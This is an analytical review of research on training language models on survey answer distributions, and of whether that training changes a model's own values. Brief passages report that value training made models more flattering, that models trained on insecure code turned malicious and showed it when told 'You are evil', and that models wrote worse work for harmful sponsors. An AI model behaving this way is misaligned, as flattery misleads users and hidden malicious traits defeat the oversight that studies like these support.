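We can roughly estimate that share for countries from Cao and colleagues' results. They trained seven models on 150 questions from the World Values Survey. They then tested the models on questions from a later part of the survey, and on eight African countries and 11 countries with medium GDP, none of which were in the training data. They repeated the tests with a randomly chosen country in the prompt instead of the right one. The scores below are 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real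 answers, so 1 is a perfect match. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Untrained, right country | Trained, random country | Trained, right country | Share of the gain that a random country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
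| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |

For six of the seven models, at least half of the improvement remains when the prompt names the wrong country. With a random country, the trained models also score almost alike, however well they scored before training. They all seem to have learned roughly the same thing about how people in general answer this survey, and less about how countries differ. The last column overstates this somewhat, because a random country will often resemble the right one. Cao and colleagues report an average drop of 16.7% from naming a random country, which would make the trained models much more sensitive to the name, but the scores in the table imply a drop of only 2 to 5%.

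The country's name mattered more on questions the model had seen in training. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3, naming a random country lowered the score by about 0.056 on those questions and by 0.020 to 0.032 on new ones. Overall scores were also higher for new countries on trained questions (0.88 to 0.89) than on new questions (about 0.78). A new country is the easier test because the model has already seen how 46 other countries answered the same question.

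The gains carried over to another survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. For ten countries from the training set, the instruction-tuned Llama-3's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767, and the share of questions on which it gave a country's most common answer rose from 47% to 56%. The improvement was about as large for the countries with medium GDP.

Cao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions, with or without training, varied less from country to country than people's answers do. In the two versions of Llama-3, which they examined most closely, training made the base model's predictions slightly more varied and the instruction-tuned model's less varied, which left both at about the same level, still below the human one. Much of the instruction-tuned model's earlier variety was probably noise, since before training it scored only 0.014 better with the right country than with a random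 one.

### Signs that the knowledge is shallow

Further evidence comes from models trained on individual answers, whose failures are at most a warning about distribution-trained ones.

Ziaei's most accurate model, Tulu 3 70B, was given a description of each respondent but did only a little better than a rule that ignores the respondent. Training on World Values Survey answers raised its accuracy on six new questions from 49.7 to 57.9%. Always giving a question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%, and always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country would have scored 63.2%. Both rules have an unfair advantage because they use the test results. But a model that had learned what people in each country think should still come close to 63.2%, and this one scored halfway between the two rules. The comparison is also uncertain because there are so few questions, and the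 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from 52.0 to 63.8%. For two of the six questions, respondents' answers had also helped determine how the descriptions characterised their values.

The trained model's answers have only half the spread of human answers, but this is no sign that the model overlooked information it had. The descriptions cover things like age, sex, country, religion and trust in others, and people who share a description still disagree about most things. Ziaei estimated that if a perfect predictor gave everyone the average answer of the people who fit the same description, the spread would be 0.31 of the human level, below the trained model's 0.50. Spread here is the standard deviation, and squaring 0.31 shows that the descriptions account for only about a tenth of the variance in people's answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language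 Models*, cite a similar finding by Hu and Collier, that traits such as age and gender explain less than 10% of the variance in most subjective judgements.

For Nigeria, the model kept only 11% of the spread, although the benchmark is also 0.31, nearly three times as much. The model's spread also fell short of the benchmark for Ethiopia and Kenya, but was about twice the benchmark for the five Western countries. So the model apparently made less use of the same kind of description when the respondent was Nigerian. However, the benchmark isn't a strict minimum, because it assumes average answers and the model gave its most likely one. If the same answer is the most common among every type of Nigerian, a model with perfect knowledge would give it every time and show no spread.

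This matters for Ziaei's most striking example, a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Ziaei explains that the model had learned the socially desirable answer. If so, the example counts against the second view, because a norm in the model would be overriding its knowledge of what Kenyans say. But 1 was the correct answer about 79% of the time, so a model with no norms that always guessed the most common answer would have produced the same result.

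The model was almost certain of its prediction for every respondent, including the two in five it got wrong. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 changed only 3.7% of its predictions, but about 42% would have changed if its confidence had matched its 58% accuracy. Ziaei concludes that raising the temperature doesn't restore the spread of answers, but didn't test temperatures above 1.0, which would have flattened the model's probabilities. Those probabilities might still rank the less likely answers sensibly.

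It is also easy to increase the spread of a model's answers without adding knowledge. When Ziaei replaced about 5% of the model's answers with those of an untrained and much less accurate Qwen model, the spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62 of the human level, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%.

Preference training can't be the only cause of such losses, because Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found an even sharper one after ordinary supervised training. They trained six instruction-tuned models of four to nine billion parameters on the answers of 20 World Values Survey respondents from each of 14 countries. They then tested the models on 80 respondents per country, prompting them with each respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. A model's answer earned full credit if it matched the respondent's and partial credit if it was close on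 an ordered scale. Training raised every model's score, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

The same measure, reversed, shows how much answers differ between respondents from different countries. People scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. The trained models had also nearly stopped using most of the options. On average, their answers covered between 1.1 and 1.7 different options, compared with 3.6 for people's answers.

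Zhang and colleagues call this cultural flattening, though the human figure of 37.9 reflects disagreement within countries as well as between them. If two countries were both split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a random person from one would disagree with a random person from the other half the time, so the measure would show a large difference between identical countries. A model that gave each type of person the most likely answer would score lower than people even if it understood every country perfectly. But this can't explain a model that uses barely more than one option for respondents from Nigeria, China and New Zealand alike.

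Some of the trained answers were also plainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about trust in people of another nationality, to which 53.8% of the human respondents answered "trust somewhat". Nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were defaulting to a cautious middle option that is near most people's answers. But on the shares they report, "trust somewhat" would have been exactly right more often and closer to people's answers on average. Even crude knowledge of this group should have led the models to choose it.

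### Why other training restored the variety

These losses seem to contradict Skobelev and colleagues, who found that training on individual answers brought models close to human variety. The training target explains part of the conflict, because nothing in Ziaei's preference training stops the model from becoming certain. But Zhang and colleagues used supervised training, so their results need another explanation.

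The way a model's answers are chosen may matter more. A model might give exactly the public's probabilities on the education question, whoever the respondent is. Its answers would be as varied as the public's if it sampled from those probabilities, but they would all be the same if it always gave the most likely one. The same model would therefore look faithful in a study that used the first method and collapsed in a study that used the second. Skobelev and colleagues' measure preserves the variety in the probabilities, while Ziaei's main results use only the most likely answer. The temperature test showed that decoding can't account for Tulu's lack of spread, but it could account for some of the difference between studies.

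Personas add to the effect. Even when each respondent is described in detail, people's answers vary among those who share a description as well as between descriptions. A single best guess per description can reproduce only the variation between descriptions, which is small in Ziaei's data. A shortage of data is a less likely cause. Zhang and colleagues' 280 training respondents could have supplied more than 8,000 answers, while about 3,000 were enough for Skobelev and colleagues' models.

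These studies therefore don't show that survey training in itself removes variety. Better evidence of shallow knowledge is that much of Cao and colleagues' gain had nothing to do with the country, and that the errors in the other studies were concentrated on particular populations. Czolgowski and Iyasele found a similar problem when they trained a LoRA adapter for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the five personas whose answers it matched worst, out of 63 defined by country, sex, age and education. The fit improved for all five, and the measured misalignment fell by 16.8%. But the worst-matched personas, which had been elderly Americans, were now elderly Chinese, and they concluded that the training had redistributed the error. A model that knew well what different groups think should be able to get better at predicting older Americans' answers without getting worse at predicting those of older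 people in China.

### When the prompt names no group

Every training prompt names a group in SubPOP and a country in Cao and colleagues' study. The loss is therefore never computed on answers to prompts that name neither, which are the kind most people give an assistant. The adapter is still active on those prompts, so the training may well affect the answers.

If the model has learned to treat the group prompt as a request for a particular group's answers, its default answers could stay much as they were or drift toward an average of the groups in the training data. Cao and colleagues' random-country scores make that drift plausible, since they suggest a large change that doesn't depend on which country the prompt names. For SubPOP, such an average would not match the American public or any other real population, because the training data give each of the 22 groups equal weight. Hindus,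 Muslims and atheists each count as much as Protestants, although in one Pew poll each made up less than 1% of respondents and Protestants made up 41%.

Neither Suh and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report how their models answer when the prompt names no group, and the prompts in the studies by Ziaei and by Zhang and colleagues always describe a respondent. Cao and colleagues say that their models are specialised for predicting surveys, and that their study can't show whether the training makes a model less biased in general use. Jo's model is a harder case for the second view because Jo trained it on the answers of the public as a whole, so its training data lacked the contrast between groups that might teach a model that the answers are other people's.

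Researchers could easily test this view directly by asking a model, with the adapter on and off, what a named group thinks, what Americans think, and what the model itself would choose. If training had improved only the model's predictions, turning the adapter on should move its answers about the group and about Americans closer to the polls but leave its own choices unchanged. If its own choices also moved toward the polls, better knowledge of other people would not be enough to explain the change.

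## The view that training changes the model's own values

On this view, learning to answer like a population changes a model's own preferences. If every training prompt names a group, the model can tie what it learns to that group. But if the prompt names no group and only asks "Which would you prefer?", training changes the answer the model gives when speaking for itself, as it does with users.

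Training could reduce the loss through thousands of separate corrections or through one general shift, such as a greater readiness to accept risk or to spend public money. A general shift improves many answers at once, so training may well produce it first. Such a shift would probably also affect answers that have nothing to do with surveys.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Utility Engineering*. They first measured the preferences of 23 existing chat models among 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, A or B. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they showed each pair in both orders because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever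 outcome it stands for.

They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Since a model's choices vary, they treat the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the means by the combined spread of the two utilities:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

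The probability that the model prefers $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$, the gap between the two options' mean utilities divided by their combined spread. If the combined spread is 1, equal means give a probability of 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices better in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

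Some evidence suggests that such choices have a common cause inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) went further and controlled which of two tasks a model chose by adding a certain direction to its activity on one task's text and subtracting it on the other's.

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of citizens who consider a contested issue. For each question, the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played six citizens, whose age, occupation, income, state and other traits came from US census data. Each citizen was equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, and each voted for one of the two outcomes. If five of the six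 chose the first outcome, its target probability was 5/6.

The loss is the cross-entropy between these shares and the model's probabilities for "A" and "B". The method is therefore a form of opinion-distribution training, except that the opinions come from a model role-playing as people. No training prompt names a group, and each question is about what "you" would prefer, so this experiment fits the view better than SubPOP does.

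Mazeika and colleagues trained the model on 80% of 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. On the other 20%, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So the training changed the model's stated preferences even when it wasn't asked to speak for anyone else. Anyone who holds that models only learn what groups think has to reply that the model now treats "you" in such questions as meaning a typical American.

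The test questions were new, but most of the outcomes in them had already appeared in training. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so a model could answer the test questions by learning a ranking of the 373 outcomes. Learning such a ranking is more than memorising answers, but much less than learning a value that applies to situations the model has never seen.

The 90.6% also suggests that the assembly wasn't very divided. If 70% of citizens favour an outcome, six drawn at random will give it a majority only 74% of the time, split evenly 19% of the time and vote against it 7% of the time. Even a perfect model could hardly have reached 90.6% unless about 70% or more of the simulated citizens agreed on the average question. That much agreement is unsurprising, since almost anyone would prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact. It means that much of the target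 was a single shared attitude, and that agreement with a majority is a poor measure of how well the model matched the share of citizens favouring each outcome on the divisive questions.

The evidence on political bias is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities that the models and simulated politicians assigned to 150 US policy proposals, and plotted them in two dimensions. They judge from the plot that training visibly reduced the model's bias, but give no figure for the change. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated both the politicians and the citizens, so the plot compares the trained model with one model's simulation of American politics. For the citizens, the researchers also instructed Llama not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. This probably placed the assembly to the right of where even-handed instructions would have put it.

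In one test, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the A-or-B choices with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and counted how often it named the option with the highest utility. The share fell from 36.6% before the assembly training to 30.0% after it. They take this as a sign that the model still uses its preferences when it answers freely. But the original model already agreed with the assembly on almost three-quarters of the choices, so its old and new preferences must have overlapped a lot. Even if its free answers hadn't changed, they could match the new preferences nearly as often as the old ones. Comparing the trained model's free answers with both sets of preferences would show which set it follows.

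The training objective also had a second term, which penalised differences between the trained model's internal states and the original model's on a large set of ordinary instructions. This discouraged wider changes, such as a shift in everyday conversation, so the absence of a shift would be weak evidence about training without the penalty.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in their replication *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accept Mazeika and colleagues' measurements but dispute what they mean. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies and lives saved, either of people of a given religion or nationality or of animals of a given species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found doesn't depend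 on their selection of models.

Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an invented competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%), so the ranking had no detectable effect. The tasks did leave room for better work, since entries written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of the time.

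Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a preference affects behaviour elsewhere. That goes a little too far. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked outcome saves lives, so the stakes may have differed too little to affect effort. When success would fund something harmful, the models' entries did get worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor. Effort is also a demanding test of a value. Someone who thinks education should come first may write no better than usual when a school stands to gain, but will still recommend the school when a friend asks where to donate. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice and refusals do follow their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

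None of these models had gone through assembly training, so the results only suggest what else might change if a model's A-or-B preferences changed. So far, a change in its advice seems more plausible than a change in its effort. Other kinds of preference question may not yield a stable ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for a flight or a hotel, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. However, the models were estimating another person's preferences, and those estimates may be less consistent than the models' own preferences.

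### Training in a profile of values

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, tried to instil values directly and then checked whether the expected opinions followed. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people by the importance of ten basic values, such as achievement, security and tradition, each scored from 1 to 6. They computed the scores of 54,763 people in the European Social Survey, sorted them into 100 clusters, and averaged the scores within each cluster and within each of 28 countries. They then trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on each of the 128 resulting profiles.

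Each profile is called a "value distribution", but it consists of ten averages and doesn't show how people within the group differ. A tradition score of 3.5 could mean that everyone is lukewarm or that half the group is devout and half indifferent, and the training would be the same in both cases. Each copy of the model therefore learned one consistent character.

The training had two parts, both built on a collection of short arguments labelled with the values they express. One argument, labelled "security", opposes school uniforms because they cost too much. In the first part, the model learned to write that it would make an argument if the profile scored every value in the argument at 3 or higher, and that it would not otherwise. In the second, the model stated how important an argument's value was to it, then rated how well the argument described it on a six-point scale. Fractional scores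 were randomly rounded up or down, so 5.2 became 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest.

Kang and colleagues tested the trained models without a profile in the prompt. For comparison, they gave untrained models the profile and definitions of the values and asked them to play the person described. The errors below are mean squared differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Value questionnaire | Everyday behaviour | Opinions |
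|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, profile in the prompt | 0.189 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, profile in the prompt | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| Trained on arguments only | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| Trained on ratings only | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Trained on both | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.099 |

The value questionnaire closely resembles the rating exercise, so the large improvement there mostly shows that the training worked. The opinion test is more informative. It compares the model's answers with the group's actual answers to 123 European Social Survey questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy, many of them on scales that the training never used. Training on a few thousand arguments and ten scores reduced the error by over a quarter compared with prompting. Adding the arguments didn't help on average, since training on ratings alone did equally well, and training on arguments alone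 did worse than no training. The gain was also uneven, and on the democracy questions the model trained on both had an error of 0.140, nearly twice that of the prompted LLaMA (0.072).

The behaviour test measures much less than its name suggests. Kang and colleagues gave the models everyday scenarios, such as not wanting one's children to eat candy for breakfast, and asked whether they would act the same way. The researchers compared the replies with the profile itself and had no record of what anyone did. For each value, half the scenarios support it and half oppose it, so a model that always answered "I agree" would score 50% on every value. Its errors would be 0.033 and 0.083 on the two profiles the paper prints in full, while the trained models' average error was 0.071. The trained models could therefore have got this result after learning very little about behaviour.

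Even the opinion result is open to doubt, because a model might do well by moving toward the typical European, whichever profile it was trained on. Cao and colleagues' random-country test could be adapted to check this by comparing each model's answers with those of a cluster it wasn't trained on. If the improvement did depend on the profile, this would be good evidence that training a model on values can change the opinions it gives in its own voice, at least when the values belong to a single coherent character.

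### From choices to self-description

Training on choices alone can also change how a model describes itself. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Tell Me About Yourself*, and Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of their experiments on open models. In the experiment closest to survey training, Bozoukov and colleagues trained Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, and how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All of its answers fitted the behaviour it had learned, though the training contained no descriptions of that behaviour.

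The test differs from the training format, because the model was trained to choose between lotteries and then had to describe itself in words. A very small change to the model was also enough to produce the effect. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer worked as reliably as a much larger adapter, and so did a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. This supports the idea that fine-tuning produces a general shift before it produces thousands of separate corrections.

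A fixed vector could also explain all of these answers without any representation of the model's own character, if it simply makes the model more likely to produce words and numbers connected with risk. Training would still have changed how the model answers as itself and outside the trained format, but "value" would be too strong a word for that change. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the change was narrow. In a second model, a vector learned from training on insecure code gave the matching answers about risk only 10 to 11% of the time. They suggest that models take on context-specific personas rather than one unified self-understanding.

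### One attitude or a divided population

The most important objection to all of this evidence is that a consistent attitude gives a model a single trait to adopt, which a divided population does not. The risk model was trained only on risky choices, each of Kang and colleagues' models learned one profile, and the members of the simulated assembly probably agreed on most questions.

To see how far the objection applies, suppose training can only add one number, $t$, to the log-odds of the riskier option on every question. If all the training answers are risky, $t$ grows without limit. If 54% of people choose the risky option, $t$ stops changing once the model chooses it with a probability of 0.54. A model that starts at 50% needs a shift of only 0.16 to get there, so it acquires almost no trait.

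But a model that starts at 5% needs a shift of 3.1, nearly twenty times as much. A divided target can therefore change a model a great deal if the model starts far to one side, as instruction-tuned models often do. In that case the model loses a firm preference without gaining a new one. In Ziaei's data, about 79% of respondents answered "never" when asked whether a man may be justified in beating his wife. A model that always answers "never", if trained to match these responses with no group named, would learn to give about a fifth of its probability to some degree of justification. If that carried over into advice, it would be a serious change in the model's values, even though no one had trained it to favour violence.

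If training only corrects frequencies, this change just removes overconfidence. The two accounts imply the same survey answer but differ about the rest of the model's behavior. If the frequency account is right, the model's advice about domestic violence stays as firm as before.

In the utility model, a probability of 54% corresponds to a utility gap of 0.10, which is close to indifference, while 84% corresponds to a gap of 1. Taken literally, this means a language model trained on a public with strong but opposed opinions would have acquired a weak one. Or it may play a different person each time it answers, some firmly in favour and some firmly against. The option-letter probabilities are the same in both cases, so researchers could distinguish them only by looking at the model's answers to several related questions.

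The effects of training a model consistently toward one value spread to other values and behaviours. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models toward each of 15 values, such as honesty or empathy, by rewarding written replies that expressed it. On new writing prompts about political issues, the models also expressed related values more often, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training toward any of the 15 values made the models more flattering and more inclined to validate what the user said. These changes are much broader than any found in the studies of survey-trained models, but the training here had a one-sided target and also used whole written replies instead of option letters. The study can't show which of these differences made the change spread.

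When the training data contain opposing attitudes and label them, models seem able to learn them separately, which is closer to learning several sets of values than to acquiring one. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models on 5,000 choices by 100 invented agents, who each gave different weights to things like the features of a condo, and reports that the models could then describe the weights behind their choices. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) trained a model on both sides of conflicting preferences about the same scenario. A user's history was then enough to steer the model toward that user's side, and it followed new and mixed preferences better than a model trained on single preferences.

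A label in the training prompts can keep even a one-sided trait out of a model's ordinary behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models to write insecure code, which can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the bad behaviour rarely appeared under normal prompts afterwards. The models had still learned it, and they showed it when told "You are evil." If group prompts work the same way, they should keep most of a group's attitudes out of a model's default answers, while training that asks only what "you" prefer would not.

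The separation was incomplete, though, because prompts that merely mentioned writing code, even secure code, also brought out some of the bad behaviour. SubPOP's group prompts state ordinary facts about a person, such as living in the South, which users often mention when they ask for advice. An assistant trained on SubPOP might then give Southerners' typical opinions as its own, even when the user hasn't asked what Southerners think.

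## Whether answers to different questions fit together

A person's values connect their answers to different questions, so someone who puts education first will tend to favour both smaller classes and more school spending. Answer frequencies describe each question separately, and the share of people who want more school spending doesn't determine how many of them also want smaller classes. So if training only corrects frequencies, a model's answers to related questions should fit together no better than before. If the model learns what groups think, its answers should correlate as the groups' answers do. If its own values change, the answers it gives for itself should shift together, including on questions left out of training.

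### What the training targets leave open

Take two yes/no questions that each split the public 50/50. The training target for both is a probability of 0.5 for yes, and very different populations produce it:

| Population | Yes to both | No to both | One yes, one no | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers closely linked | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Answers unrelated | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Answers opposed | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.8 |

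A model with a loss of zero fits all three equally well. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) gives an extreme version of the example, in which everybody in one population answers both questions alike and everybody in another gives a different answer to each. The shares are still identical, although the two populations have no pair of answers in common.

Group prompts add some of the missing information. Suppose the public consists of two equally large parties, and 95% of one party but only 5% of the other say yes to each question. If the answers are unrelated within each party, about 90% of the first party and almost nobody in the second say yes to both, or about 45% of the public. The correlation is 0.81, practically the same as in the closely linked population. A model can therefore learn this link from the two parties' shares without seeing two answers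 from the same person.

In general, for answers $X$ and $Y$ and groups $G$, the covariance (the correlation before scaling) has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid G)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid G],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid G]\big)$$

The last term depends only on the groups' shares, which are the training targets. The term before it is the average link inside the groups, which the targets don't include. How tightly the targets limit the overall correlation depends on how far apart the groups are. If the parties' shares are 95% and 5%, the correlation must be between 0.8 and 1. If they are 60% and 40%, it can be anything from −0.6 to 1, and it is only 0.04 if the answers are unrelated inside each party.

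Whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated within a group depends on how researchers collect them. If they put each question in a separate prompt that names only the group, the sampled answers are independent within the group, whatever the model has learned. If they leave earlier answers in the prompt, the new answer may depend on them, but training never rewarded the model for getting that dependence right.

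SubPOP comes close to providing that reward, because its group prompt is an earlier survey question with the answer filled in. People who said yes to one question are a group like any other. The share of that group who say yes to a second question, together with the overall share who say yes to each question, determines exactly how answers to the two questions are related. Training on groups defined by their opinions on many issues, as well as by traits such as region, would therefore teach these relationships without changing the loss.

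### Identical shares, different links

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, produced a version of this example with real surveys. They gave models with no survey training the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real US respondents and had each model answer as those people. They then adjusted the answers until the shares among Democrats, independents and Republicans matched those in a separate human sample. For comparison, they drew answers at random from each party's human shares, without using a language model. A model that had learned the three parties' distributions perfectly, and answered one question at a time from a prompt naming only the party, would produce answers in the same way as these random draws.

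The table gives results for 14 questions in five policy areas, such as climate and veterans' care. The correlation is the average strength of the link between answers in different areas. Reliability is how closely a simulated person's answers agree when the same questions are asked twice. Each is relative to the human figure.

| Respondents | Correlation across areas | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
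| Random draws from party shares | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, adjusted | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-4-26B, adjusted | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| A second human sample | about 1.06 | 1.00 |

The three simulated populations have the same party shares, but their correlations range from half to twice the human level. Even the 0.49 overstates how much party shares contribute. The measure ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, so chance keeps it above zero. Draws from the whole public's shares, which contain no links between answers, still scored 0.37. Random draws from party shares did better on the General Social Survey, where they reached 0.66. Still, much of the correlation between Americans' opinions on different issues seems to exist within parties, and a model can't learn that part from party distributions.

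Before the adjustment, the language models' simulated respondents were too consistent. Their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The highest figures came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered all of a person's questions in one reply, so its earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. The models may have learned more about how attitudes are linked than their simulated respondents show. Bang and colleagues cite Ma and Powell (2025), who found that models predict fairly well which attitudes go together across the population as a whole.

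The reliability column covers the simplest link, between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions. A model that matches a 50/50 split perfectly and samples a new answer each time will change its answer half the time. On the 14 policy questions, people moved to the other side of the scale in only 8.1% of cases after ten days. So a model can match the public's shares well while giving answers that don't resemble any one person's stable opinion.

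Bang and colleagues got closer to human respondents by giving each simulated person lasting traits, namely a level of interest in politics, disagreements with their own party on particular issues, and ratings of six of Schwartz's values. With Qwen, the correlation fell to 1.10 and the reliability rose to 0.95, after a further step that sharpened each person's answers. The stated disagreements corrected the correlations most. The values helped much less. Leaving them out raised the error in the correlations from 1.68 to 1.78 with Qwen but lowered it from 1.84 to 1.74 with Gemma, so telling a model what a person values didn't reliably make the answers fit together as people's do. However, Bang and colleagues drew the value ratings at random, independently of each other and of the person's party, and ratings measured in real people might help more.

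### Single answers and whole questionnaires

The most direct evidence on survey training comes from Huang and colleagues. They used the 21 questions in the European Social Survey that measure Schwartz's ten values, with two or three questions for each value. Each question briefly describes a person and asks respondents how much that person is like them. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on individual answers from 28,268 people, one question at a time, with the respondent's country, gender, age, education and type of area in the prompt. With enough data, training on individual answers has the same optimum as training on the distributions.

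To measure the links, they used Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how well a set of $r$ questions hangs together:

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\sum_j Y_j\big)}\right)$$

If the answers $Y_j$ are unrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances and alpha is 0. For the closely linked population in the example above, alpha is 0.89. The table shows how far each model's figures were from the human figures. The error in shares is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between human and simulated answers to single questions.

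| Training | New countries: shares | New countries: alpha | New values: shares | New values: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0.507 |
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.493 | 0.024 | 0.363 |
| Earlier answers in the prompt | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.078 |

In new countries, training on single questions removed 83% of the error in the shares but only 21% of the error in alpha. In an international survey of teachers, the same training cut another model's error in the shares from 0.150 to 0.016, but its error in alpha rose slightly, from 0.811 to 0.817.

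Part of this result follows from the method. Huang and colleagues sampled each answer separately, so the model's answers could be linked only through differences in people's backgrounds. They didn't test whether the model would connect its answers if it could see its earlier ones. Adding those answers to the prompt, without further training, would show whether training on single questions had taught the model anything about the links or damaged what it already knew.

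Training with a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt sharply reduced the error in alpha but made the predicted shares somewhat less accurate. The combined method avoids most of this loss of accuracy by using two adapters. One learns the shares from single questions. The other learns from complete questionnaires, with the questions in random order, and generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated person. The method then reweights the candidates until their shares match the first adapter's predictions. A language model can thus learn from survey data how answers to different questions are related, provided that the data show which answers came from the same person.

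What the model learned extended to new values. The training questions covered universalism, security, achievement and hedonism, and the "new values" columns cover the other six, such as tradition and power. This doesn't require much understanding of values, because two portraits of a traditional person resemble each other and a model could do well by giving similar questions similar answers. Schwartz made a stronger claim, that the values form a circle in which neighbours such as power and achievement go together and opposites such as power and universalism conflict. Huang and colleagues compared the joint answers to pairs of values, on which the combined method had an error of 0.059 and single-question training 0.099, but they didn't test the order of the circle. The combined method's error in alpha for new values was about 11 times the typical difference between two samples of human respondents.

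### Correlations and regressions in other studies

Well before these experiments, researchers noticed that simulated answers can match the share of people who choose each option without matching how answers relate to each other or to people's traits. Skobelev and colleagues cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), whose simulated respondents could match aggregate figures but not the results of regressions, which estimate how each trait relates to an opinion when the other traits stay fixed. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports something similar for four families of open models, whose answers agreed well with the World Values Survey on average but were correlated differently.

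Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, compared data from 15 models with seven real surveys on five types of statistical pattern, including associations between pairs of variables. They also found preliminary evidence that fine-tuning one model on 1,000 survey records made its data more realistic on surveys outside the training set. A survey record normally contains many answers from one person, so a model trained on such records can learn how a person's answers to different questions are related. Opinion distributions for separate questions leave out this information, so the improvement isn't evidence that training on them would have the same effect.

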